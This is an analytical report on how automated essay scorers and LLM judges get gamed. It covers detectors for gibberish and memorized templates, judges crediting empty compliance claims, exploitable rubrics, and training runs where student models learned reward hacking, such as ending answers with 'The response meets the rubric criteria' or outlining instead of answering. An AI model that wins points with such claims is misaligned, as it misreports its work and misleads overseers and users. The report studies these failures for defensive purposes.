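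| Unfamiliar vocabulary | Too little of the text consists of words from the software's training essays | Expert rater | Experts gave 97% to 100% a zero for ideas |
| Unusual scores | The software's two models disagree widely, or a very short essay scores above the minimum | Expert rater | Experts gave 8% to 48% a zero for ideas |

The copying flag gave about 125,000 essays a zero. No person scored them, so the results can't show how many zeros were mistaken. A child who copied a long passage and added one good sentence may have received the same zero as a child who added nothing.

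Expert ratings do show false alarms from the other two flags. In grade 3, experts gave some credit for ideas to about 3% of the 1,868 essays caught by the vocabulary flag, so an automatic zero would have taken points from about 55 children. The agency suggested that this flag was so accurate it might not need human review. The flag for unusual scores is useful only because a person then reads the essay, since most of the essays it picked out were legitimate. In grade 6, experts gave 48% of the essays it flagged a zero for ideas and 7% full marks.

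### A detector for gibberish

Cahill and colleagues detected BABEL essays using measurements that e-rater already made. They chose 100 questions from five writing tasks and generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each question. They also took about 97,000 student essays that human raters had scored above zero. They matched the two groups on e-rater's scores so the detector couldn't tell them apart by score alone. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether an essay came from BABEL. They trained it on 80% of the essays, and it classified the remaining 41,260 without error.

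Detection was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange. Cahill and colleagues compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 1.00 on all five tasks for e-rater's measure of sophisticated vocabulary, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 for its measure of coherence. E-rater's scoring formula had rewarded BABEL's rare words however abnormal their frequency was, and the detector used that abnormality to flag the essays.

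The detector also raised few false alarms. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives the total as 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given 89 of these a score of 1 or less or marked them unscorable, and had given the other a 2. In a high-stakes test, a flag would only send the essay to another person.

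Perelman objects that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", and expects e-rater to keep missing the padding and rare words that students can learn to use without BABEL. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write gibberish like BABEL's, and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable prose would be harder to identify. The essays in their perfect test result came from the same generator and answered the same questions as the training essays, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle essays from a different generator or a coached student.

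Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure that comes closer to capturing meaning. They averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in an essay, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. An essay about snow that mentions ice and winter should score higher than one that mentions gluttony and libertarians. On four tasks, this measure separated BABEL essays from genuine ones well, with Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics of 0.90 to 0.98.

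On the fifth task, a summary of two sources, the statistic was only 0.60, so at any cut-off the share of BABEL essays flagged can exceed the share of honest essays flagged by at most 60 percentage points. A cut-off that caught 90% of the BABEL essays would also flag at least 30% of the honest ones. Even where the measure works well, it rewards related words rather than reasoning, so a string of keywords on one subject could score well.

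### Memorized templates

Some test takers memorize whole templates made of shell language. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe how Pearson detects them in PTE Academic, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad. In one template that circulates on test-preparation websites, the writer only has to insert the topic into ready-made sentences. Its introduction includes the phrase "which will result in a well-supported conclusion", whether or not the essay goes on to provide any support.

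Pearson's scoring system had given zeros to off-topic answers since 2009, but a template with the topic inserted can seem relevant. In 2022 the company added a template detector. To build it, researchers used software to find passages that recurred across large numbers of essays. They removed phrases that any well-organized essay might contain and traced each template to a website or forum that recommended it.

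The detector measures how closely an answer resembles known templates, how dense its templated text is, how much original content it has and how coherent it is. It combines these into a "gaming score" between 0 and 1, which predicts whether a human rater would judge the answer to be gamed. An answer whose gaming score is above a threshold receives a zero.

Pearson's human raters flag an answer only if much of it is memorized and the rest neither addresses the question adequately nor shows a good-faith attempt to answer it. The second condition protects a student who opens with a stock paragraph and then makes a real argument. Applying it is close to deleting the suspect sentences and grading what remains. The detector only predicts the raters' judgment, but because it measures original content and coherence, it comes closer to assessing substance than a list of banned phrases would.

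To validate the detector, two raters independently judged 2,000 essays. They agreed on 1,530 (76.5%). Among these, the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had flagged. Pearson reviewed the 16, found large amounts of known template text in each, and concluded that the detector was right each time. On 1,000 spoken answers, the raters agreed on 823, and the detector produced no false positives.

These figures probably make the detector look better than it is, because they leave out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, presumably the hardest cases. The explanation for the 16 also covers only the first of the two conditions, since an essay can contain a lot of template text and still answer the question. Pearson set a high threshold to avoid punishing honest writers, so it accepted that some gamed answers would get through.

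The detector also depends on Pearson finding new templates. The company searches websites and social media for them, looks for new patterns in test takers' answers, and updates its collection. Pearson can find templates this way because they have to circulate among students to be of much use. In reinforcement learning, however, a model can learn to favor a new phrase within a single training run, before anyone has added it to a list.

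### Deciding when a person should read

Having people read essays is the most direct way to make a score depend on what an essay says, but it is expensive. How much protection it gives depends on what triggers it. Under the GRE's older rule, a person read every essay, and ETS used e-rater only to check that person's score. If the two scores differed too much, a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). A trick that fooled only e-rater could therefore do no more than prompt a second human reading.

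In Texas, the software scores every answer and people read only some of them. In spring 2024, human scores replaced the machine's for about 2.7 million of the 9.7 million answers. The state chose about 930,000 of these at random and about 220,000 because they were flagged. The other 1.6 million had low confidence values. Cambium calculates these values with a statistical model that uses patterns in the scorer's outputs to predict whether the machine's score will match a human's. Answers with confidence values in the lowest tenth go to a person.

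The confidence values identified answers that were hard to score. On short answers with low confidence, the software matched the human score 15 percentage points less often than on randomly chosen ones, while agreement between two people fell by only 6 points. But the confidence model learned from ordinary students' answers, so a low value mainly indicates a borderline case. A trick that raised the scores of both underlying models might produce a wrong score with a high confidence value. The random sample would help the state notice if such a trick became common, but it would miss about nine in ten of the answers that used it.

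Pearson added human raters in 2024 for two speaking tasks in which test takers often recite templates. The rater sees a label such as "Some evidence of gaming" beside the answer. If the rater's content score differs from the machine's, a senior rater decides. In a trial with 998 test takers, speaking scores under the old and new systems correlated .95, which suggests that most people's results would change little. The raters in the trial didn't see the labels, so the trial couldn't show whether the labels help raters recognize templates.

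### Retraining neural scorers

Developers of neural scorers can try to remove the weakness itself through adversarial training. They add altered essays to the training examples, with the low scores the essays deserve, so that the scorer learns to mark such essays down. One of the five scorers that Kabra and colleagues tested had been trained this way, on essays with shuffled paragraphs and essays that answered the wrong question. Kabra and colleagues tried a wider range of alterations and concluded that none of the five scorers was robust, so training on two kinds of bad essay evidently hadn't taught this scorer to reject bad essays in general.

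*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training made short-answer graders significantly less susceptible to gaming. It worked especially well when the researchers combined several graders, either by majority vote or with a regression that weighted their outputs. An answer that fools one grader may not fool the others, though combining them helps less if they share a weakness. The researchers also found GPT-4 promising at recognizing gaming strategies and appropriately scoring the answers that use them.

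Singla and colleagues built detectors for altered essays and left the scorers unchanged. The detectors look for unusual patterns in how much each word contributes to the score, such as a few inserted words with very large effects. Their accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Singla and colleagues proposed using them to choose essays for human review and ran a small pilot at a language-testing company.

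When cheating is rare, a detector with 90% accuracy can flag more honest essays than tricked ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 essays contain a trick, and that the detector is right about 90% of tricked essays and 90% of honest ones. It will flag 90 tricked essays and 990 honest ones, so 11 of every 12 flagged essays will be honest. That may be acceptable if a person reads the flagged essays, but not if they automatically receive a zero.

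### A test with AI-written essays

Essays by language models are a useful check on whether a scorer now depends on substance, because nobody designed them to fool it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions. Both e-rater and experienced GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6.

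E-rater gave every model's essays a higher average score than human raters. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from people. The gap was largest for the original 13-billion-parameter Llama, an early model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. People gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. Years after ETS developed the BABEL detector, e-rater could still overrate poor essays by more than two points. In a real test, an advisory might have sent some of these essays to a person, but the score itself still depended heavily on polished language.

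In *AI-assisted Writing*, on ETS's website, Hao (2026) replies that these results don't mean e-rater is flawed. ETS trained it on human essays, in which good grammar and organization usually accompany good reasoning, and AI has weakened that connection. This explains the inflated scores, but it is also a familiar weakness of using grammar and organization as proxies for reasoning. Hao describes screening in 2026 much as ETS researchers did a decade earlier, with checks for essays that are off topic, repetitive, memorized, or unusually short or long. He wants screening to also check for AI-written text on tests that forbid it, and future scorers to give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis.

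### What real test takers did

Researchers achieved most of the spectacular successes in fooling essay scorers. The best evidence that ordinary test takers also try comes from Pearson, where Hughes and Clesham call memorized answers by far the most common gaming strategy. Many other strategies are based on false beliefs about the software. Some test takers imitate a British accent or speak like a robot because coaches have told them that the software gives higher scores for it. These attempts show that people want to game the scorer, but not that they succeed.

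Judging by the Texas figures, different populations use different tricks. Repetition was almost absent from the children's essays. Copying from the question or passage was common, but a child who can't think of anything to write may copy without trying to deceive anyone. The 90 essays that the BABEL detector flagged are also ambiguous. One refers to the "perusing" section of the test, apparently meaning the reading section, and calls its methods "conceivable" instead of "possible". The writer may have been swapping in fancier synonyms, or may have had poor English.

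Coaching also predates machine scoring. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where human readers found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The readers recognized the pattern because they saw many of the essays together. A scorer that grades each essay separately would miss it unless its developers also compare essays with one another, as Pearson does.

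Nobody outside the testing companies can check much of this. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could hardly reproduce their exact results, because ETS's data and software are proprietary. Hughes and Clesham don't report how many test takers received a zero for using a template, how many templated answers the detector missed, or how much a template raised scores before 2022.

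## Do LLM judges credit claims when the answer stays the same?

The before-and-after test that Higgins and Heilman proposed for essay scorers also works for LLM judges. To learn whether a judge credits claims, researchers could take an answer about soap that never mentions hard water and add the sentence "This answer also covers the effect of hard water." The answer still fails the hard-water criterion, so a correct judge would still mark the criterion as unmet. Over many such pairs, the effect of the claim is:

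Δ = P(met | answer with the claim) − P(met | answer without it)

Here P is the share of verdicts that mark the criterion as met. The subtraction removes cases where the judge would have credited the missing content anyway. A third version, with a neutral sentence of the same length, would show whether the judge responds to the claim or to any extra text.

The two versions in such a test differ only in the claim, and no model is trained, so a consistent rise in the score must come from the judge giving credit for the claim itself. The test can't show that a model would learn to make such claims, which would take a training run. If the score doesn't rise, that result covers only the wordings the researchers tried, while a training run tries many thousands of answers.

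Checking that a judge gives the same verdict twice doesn't show whether it credits empty claims, because a judge that credited them every time would be perfectly consistent. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability, which is consistency over repeated measurements, from validity, which is whether the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. They argue that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability.

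### Adding one sentence

Walsh and Ivan came close to the ideal test when they added a sentence naming the skill under assessment, and the average score stayed almost the same. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.07 standard deviations, so an average gain of more than about 0.08 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. The sample was large enough to detect small effects and included similar numbers of weak, middling and strong answers. For the stock sentence promising respectful conduct, the interval ran from 0.08 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain that gain.

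The sentence naming the skill may have had little effect because the grader scores answers by the behaviors they describe, and that sentence describes none. Most rubric judges decide directly whether an answer meets a criterion, so the result may not carry over to them. An average near zero could also combine gains on some answers with losses on others. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so it could still reinforce such a sentence on prompts where the sentence raised the score.

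LLM judges sometimes reward wording that leaves the substance unchanged. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions of math problems. All 14 judges they tested were susceptible, and larger models were not much more resistant. This supports the first link for judges available in 2025. But the researchers designed the wording to persuade, and a model in training would have to find something equally effective by itself.

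### Which qualities sway a judge

Another approach starts from existing answers that differ in many ways at once, and uses statistics to separate the influences. For *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. The judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as correctness, warmth and verbosity. They made each of these comparisons twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and the researchers kept only the results that stayed the same. They then fitted a model that predicts each judge's choices from its attribute comparisons:

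P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. Each w is the weight of an attribute, b is a general leaning towards A or B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. In a version of the model that used the judges' majority view of each attribute, the largest positive weight for the judge Gemma-4-31B was 0.52, for following instructions. All else equal, the odds that this judge prefers A are e^(2 × 0.52), or about 2.8, times as high when A follows the instructions better as when B does.

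Cao and colleagues compared attributes across judges by dividing the size of each weight by that judge's average, then taking the mean over all 21 judges. A value of 1 marks an attribute of average influence. The measure ignores whether an attribute counts for or against an answer, so harmfulness ranks first even though it counts against. The last column of the table shows how often two judges agreed on which answer had more of an attribute when they disagreed about which answer was better.

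| Attribute | Influence on judges' choices | Agreement on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 91.5% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Following instructions | 2.28 | 74.6% |
| Calibration (confidence that matches the evidence) | 1.94 | 62.4% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 84.4% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 85.0% |

Assertiveness ranked 62nd of the 87 attributes. Its weight may understate the effect of a bold tone, because the model divides that effect among overlapping attributes such as confidence, assertiveness and forcefulness. Still, all three have far less weight than correctness. Once correctness and instruction-following are accounted for, assertiveness apparently has little further effect on which answer a judge prefers.

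In the same study, assertiveness has a stronger link with the datasets' own labels, which record the answer that people or other AI systems preferred, or that a benchmark counts as better. The more assertive answer matched the label 64.9% of the time, and the more verbose one 58.7%. These figures don't measure what sways judges, and they don't hold other attributes fixed, so assertive answers may have matched the labels because they were better in other ways.

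The low weight on assertiveness doesn't rule out a problem with compliance claims, because the model uses the judge's own view of correctness as an input. If "I have verified every step" convinces a judge that an answer is correct, the model attributes the judge's choice to correctness. Judges could plausibly be misled this way, since two judges that preferred different answers agreed on which had the correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for which was more verbose. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research in which LLM judges confused separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

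### One criterion or the whole list

A judge's verdict on a criterion can also change when the answer and the criterion stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and AI systems to check against 57 rules, which the researchers simplified from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Sometimes a judge saw a single rule, and sometimes it saw all 57 and had to give a verdict on each one.

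In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI gives typical doses and says that in the parent's place it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke it, but given all 57 rules, it found no violation. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe another AI reply that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, given only the relevant rule, judged that the reply encouraged illegal behavior, but given the whole list, it judged that the reply encouraged safe behavior.

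The share of answers that judges found to break a rule changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost all of these changes were towards leniency. The judges' overall verdicts nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same reply, so the difference didn't come from combining those verdicts incorrectly.

Liao and colleagues also compared each overall verdict with the one implied by checking every rule separately. These verdicts conflicted on roughly 10% to 30% of the exchanges with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, since an answer that breaks any one rule fails the whole set. If each separate check had a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm on 68% of flawless answers. Comparing verdicts on the same rule avoids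 this problem but can't show which verdict is right. Many of the largest changes involved rules such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", which a judge may apply too strictly when it checks them alone.

Rubric judges often see all the criteria at once. If they behave in the same way, a longer rubric would make them more likely to credit an answer for a criterion it fails. This would weaken the incentive to supply content even if no answer contained a compliance claim. Suppose a criterion is worth ten points, and the judge gives credit to 40% of the answers that don't meet it. Adding the missing content then gains six points on average instead of ten, which narrows the score gap between good and bad answers.

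However, rubrics often have 20 items or fewer, and many items ask for a specific fact, which leaves less room for interpretation than a rule like "Be warm". Liao and colleagues didn't add compliance claims to the answers or train a model on the judges' verdicts, so we still don't know how much their finding matters for rubric training.

Checking each criterion separately would remove the influence of the others, and Liao and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, RubricEval, got better results that way. But with 20 criteria and 16 answers to each prompt, the judge would have to run 320 times instead of 16. Making the judge work through the whole list before its overall verdict takes less computation, and it reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges but increased it for two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match the verdicts it gave when checking each criterion separately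 reduced its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%.

### When the rubric rewards an unsupported answer

If a rubric calls for an empty assertion, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models write such rubrics. They built 169 tasks, each pairing a small set of documents with a question that presses for a confident answer but that the documents can't settle. An honest answer has to explain why the requested conclusion can't be reached. For each task, they also prepared a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims the documents don't support.

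A language model first writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and an honest one the researchers prepared in advance. Finally, Opus 5 checks its own answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus 5's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

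One task requires a single, unhedged percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection and give no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded 15 of 100 points for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer that asserted 0.0% received all 100 points, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents supported no estimate, received 36.

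The next table gives the share of rubrics exploited for seven of the eleven models tested and for two fixed rubrics. The set of 45 hard tasks includes only tasks for which at least two of three reference models had already written exploitable rubrics, so exploitation rates on it are high by design.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
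| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric favoring decisive answers | Not tested | 64% |
| Rubric based on the certificate | Not tested | 0% |

On the hard tasks, seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were exploitable at least as often as the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker exactly what to assert. The zero for certificate-based rubrics is limited evidence of their robustness, because the same certificate determined both the rubric and the final check.

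The rates also depend heavily on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the exploited share was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The ranking of rubric writers is more informative than any single percentage, though it also comes from only one checker.

Because Opus 5 wrote a new answer for each rubric, the benchmark doesn't measure how a judge responds to a claim added to an unchanged answer. In the ivermectin case, the judge followed its instructions, and the rubric was at fault. The result still matters for training, since a model could earn those points by sounding certain without evidence.

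A smaller experiment had no attacker. An ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the researchers checked which answer scored highest on the rubric. Five tasks had no honest answers, but on the other 13 the top-scoring answer was always honest. So these rubrics could pick out an honest answer when the answers weren't written to target them. A policy in reinforcement learning falls between the two experiments, because it usually can't read the rubric but adjusts to the scores over many rounds.

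### Larger and newer judges

In *JudgeProfile*, larger judges agreed with the datasets' labels more often, but only up to a point. Within the Qwen3.5 family, agreement rose from 47.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 63.8% at 4 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. It was slightly lower at 122 billion (69.0%) and 397 billion (69.1%), although those two models use only part of their parameters for each token. Kimi-K3, the largest judge at 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 72.7%, about one percentage point more than Gemma-4-31B. Many of the labels record personal preferences, so even an excellent judge couldn't match them all.

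Very small judges have the more basic fault of favoring an answer for its position. When the two smallest Qwen models compared attributes, they chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time, so training against such a judge would reward answers mostly by chance.

Newer models write rubrics that are harder to exploit. On the hard tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics*, the exploitation rate fell from 71% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36% for Opus 5, and from 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Sonnet 5. Qin and colleagues also regraded 60 pairs of answers with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, using the same rubrics, and a stronger judge never changed the final verdict on whether the rubric was exploited. Only 10 of the 60 pairs included an answer that violated its certificate, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

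Recent models are also still lenient towards long lists. Liao and colleagues found this leniency in all six of their judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026. They tested smaller, cheaper models rather than the most capable ones, but developers often choose cheap judges for training because each run needs so many verdicts.

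## Training runs in which models learned to claim compliance

The most direct evidence that a model can learn to claim compliance comes from Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, who were comparing ways to prepare small models for rubric-based reinforcement learning. One of their models increasingly earned high scores by saying that its answers met the rubric. Other developers have seen similar behavior in models they prepared differently, which helps show what causes it.

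### Two ways to prepare a student

The small models, called students, had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results on compliance claims come from Qwen2.5 students trained and evaluated on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions whose rubrics award points but never subtract them. The set supplied 28,918 training questions and 500 evaluation questions. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, returned only a yes or no for each criterion.

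Xinpeng Wang and colleagues compared two ways for a larger model to teach a student model before reinforcement learning. Only the teacher could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote four answers to each question, and the student learned to reproduce them token by token.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher comments on every step. At each position, the teacher reads the question, the rubric and the student's text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities:

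D = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the teacher's 256 most probable tokens. D is large when a token is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. If the student has written "One end of a soap molecule attracts", the teacher might give "water" a probability of 60% and "grease" 30%, and the student would learn that both are good continuations. Training on a finished answer would give the student only the word the teacher happened to write.

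The researchers then trained both kinds of student further with reinforcement learning, using the same settings and eight answers to each question. They also trained students with reinforcement learning alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored highest on all three benchmarks, two scientific and one medical.

### Answers that announced their own success

To find compliance claims, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues searched the answers for certain words and phrases, including mentions of the rubric and statements about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each point. A program removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

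| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | Student began with teacher-written answers | Student began with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score from the training judge | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

In the run that began with teacher-written answers, the detector flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, and regrading lowered their scores by an average of 0.57. Most of that loss came from the judge's second reading, which lowered the overall mean to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. The model that had accepted the claims during training could therefore reject most of them when instructed to look for them.

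One statistical physics task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution and the partition function for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of particles at a given temperature, and the partition function is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to one. In the reproduced excerpt, the student trained on teacher-written answers gives no formula. It states that a count of the arrangements comes first, followed by the partition function and the final distribution. It also describes its argument as factual and its sections as clearly labeled. The answer ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and the judge scored it 1.000.

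This answer also contains the claim that it is "at least 7000 words long". That is roughly 9,000 tokens, and the judge could process at most 8,192 at once, including the question and the rubric. An answer that long would not have fit, so the claim should have counted against the answer.

The distilled student answered the same question with formulas:

Z = Σ e^(−βE)  and  P = e^(−βE) / Z

Here E is the energy of an arrangement, β depends on the temperature, and the sum for Z includes only arrangements in which the particles are far enough apart. Much of this is the textbook definition with the constraint added. A physicist might want more of a derivation, but a reader can check it and use it. The judge gave it 0.648.

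Such verdicts make the habit hard to unlearn. At step 600 of the run that began with teacher-written answers, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, a student that replaced an announcement with a real derivation would have gained no points. In the other groups the scores differed, but an announcement with full marks would still have scored higher than an honest answer that met only some of the criteria.

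### How much content was lost

The examples and the share of flagged answers leave little doubt that the student learned to make these claims. The amount of content its answers lost is less certain, because the estimate depends on a phrase detector and a single judge.

The detector can flag a good answer that describes itself, and it misses shortcuts that use other words. Unflagged answers kept their original scores, so in the distillation run, where the detector flagged only 1.7% of answers, regrading could have lowered the mean by at most 0.017, even if every flagged answer had dropped to zero. The small drop from 0.894 to 0.889 therefore mostly reflects how few answers the detector flagged, and isn't independent evidence that the rest were substantive.

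The judge is a second source of doubt. The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rewards, the original scores and the stricter scores. An instruction to be suspicious and quote evidence might also make any judge harsher, even towards honest answers. Regrading a sample of unflagged answers would have measured this effect, but the paper reports no such comparison and no check against human readers.

For the main comparison of training methods, another judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer to the 500 evaluation questions. It had similar instructions to discount claims. The table gives its mean scores on RubricHub Science.

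| Training | 3-billion-parameter student | 7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| Teacher-written answers only | 0.606 | 0.682 |
| Distillation only | 0.642 | 0.705 |
| Teacher-written answers, then reinforcement learning | 0.682 | 0.815 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.735 | 0.829 |

These results are much more favorable to the students that began with teacher-written answers. Reinforcement learning raised their scores by 0.076 and 0.133, even though the judge was supposed to ignore empty claims. The 7-billion-parameter student finished only 0.014 behind its distilled counterpart, compared with a gap of 0.485 in the regraded training answers.

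Several differences between the two tests could explain this. GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that an answer had substituted claims for content, so it may have let many doubtful cases through. The evaluation also used different questions and a lower sampling temperature, which makes unusual wording rarer, and the scores may come from a different point in training. The answers were emptier than the table suggests if GPT-4o-mini was too lenient, or better than 0.404 suggests if the stricter Qwen3-32B was too harsh. Human grades would be needed to tell which grader was more accurate.

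Xinpeng Wang and colleagues don't state which student model produced the figures of 75.2% and 0.404. The default settings they list for the 3-billion-parameter student would produce exactly 4,096 answers per training step, from 512 questions with eight answers each. But the larger student may have used the same settings, and a related comparison of judges used the larger student. Both students are small by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might supply the content more easily, and so gain less from claiming to have done so, or it might write more persuasive claims.

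### Instructions in place of an answer

In a second run, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues still showed the teacher the rubric, but asked it for a complete answer instead of telling it to maximize the score. The student then developed a different shortcut, increasingly writing instructions for producing an answer during reinforcement learning.

The question of why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting comes from this run. The student's answer received all 30 points. Its bullet points include instructions to give a numerical example in which 100,000 writes shorten a drive's life by 10%, to discuss performance, and, in the last bullet, to state in a final answer that defragmentation is unnecessary. The last bullet contains the correct conclusion, so a judge could reasonably give some credit for it. But the answer never explains why defragmentation is unnecessary, as the question required.

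To measure the habit, the researchers flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This rule also catches legitimate advice, such as a list of steps for a laboratory procedure. By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. After distillation, the rule flagged few answers and regrading changed the mean score little.

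If regrading changed only the flagged answers' scores, as in the first run, those answers lost an average of 0.74 points each. They must then have averaged at least 0.74 before regrading, while the other answers averaged no more than 0.63. The training judge would have scored the outlines higher than the other answers, which would explain why outlines became more common.

### Did the claims come from the teacher?

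Xinpeng Wang and colleagues suggest that the student first copies claims from the teacher's answers, and that reinforcement learning then makes these claims more common because the judge accepts them. Distillation may protect the student because the student never has to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher.

The second step has good support. Claims of compliance became more frequent during reinforcement learning, when the student was no longer copying anything, so imitation alone would not explain the continuing rise. The judge also gave high scores to answers that contained these claims.

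The first step is harder to confirm. The teacher's default instructions included "Do NOT mention the rubric, points, or scoring explicitly." If the teacher always followed this instruction, the student could not have copied a sentence about meeting the rubric criteria. It could still have copied milder self-descriptions, such as a remark that every section has a clear label, because the instructions did not forbid those. The teacher may also have sometimes failed to follow the instruction. Because the student never saw a rubric, its repeated mentions of one are weak evidence that some of the teacher's answers mentioned one too.

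Reinforcement learning could amplify these claims even if they are rare at first. If one answer in 100 contains a claim when training starts, about 8% of groups of eight answers will include at least one, or roughly 40 of the 512 groups in each training step. The habit can grow quickly if the judge favors the claim in most of those groups. However, such a low starting rate also weakens the case that the habit came from the teacher. A student might describe its own answer that often without ever having seen the teacher's answers, since its original training included a great deal of text in which writers comment on their work.

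Three measurements would help settle the matter: the share of flagged answers among those the teacher wrote, the share just after the student learned from them, and the share when the student went straight to reinforcement learning. The paper's text gives none of them. It does report that reinforcement learning alone reached a mean score of 0.620 or 0.651 from GPT-4o-mini, but readers cannot tell from a score whether the answers contained claims.

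Removing the instruction to maximize the score did not prevent hacking in the second run, so that instruction can't be the only cause. The teacher's answers may still have determined the form of the shortcut. A rubric item typically says that the response discusses or provides something, so a teacher that follows the rubric closely might structure its answers around those verbs. The student could then have kept the structure and dropped the content. This is speculation, and a single run of each kind can't separate the effect of the instructions from chance.

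It is also not obvious that distillation would filter out claims of compliance. When the student reaches the end of an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to what could come next. If it assigns a high probability to a sentence praising the answer, distillation teaches the student to write one. The two methods also differ in other ways that could affect hacking. Distilled students kept more variety in their writing, as measured by the entropy of their token probabilities, and their reinforcement learning was more stable. They also started reinforcement learning with somewhat better answers to scientific questions, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, so they may have had less need for a shortcut.

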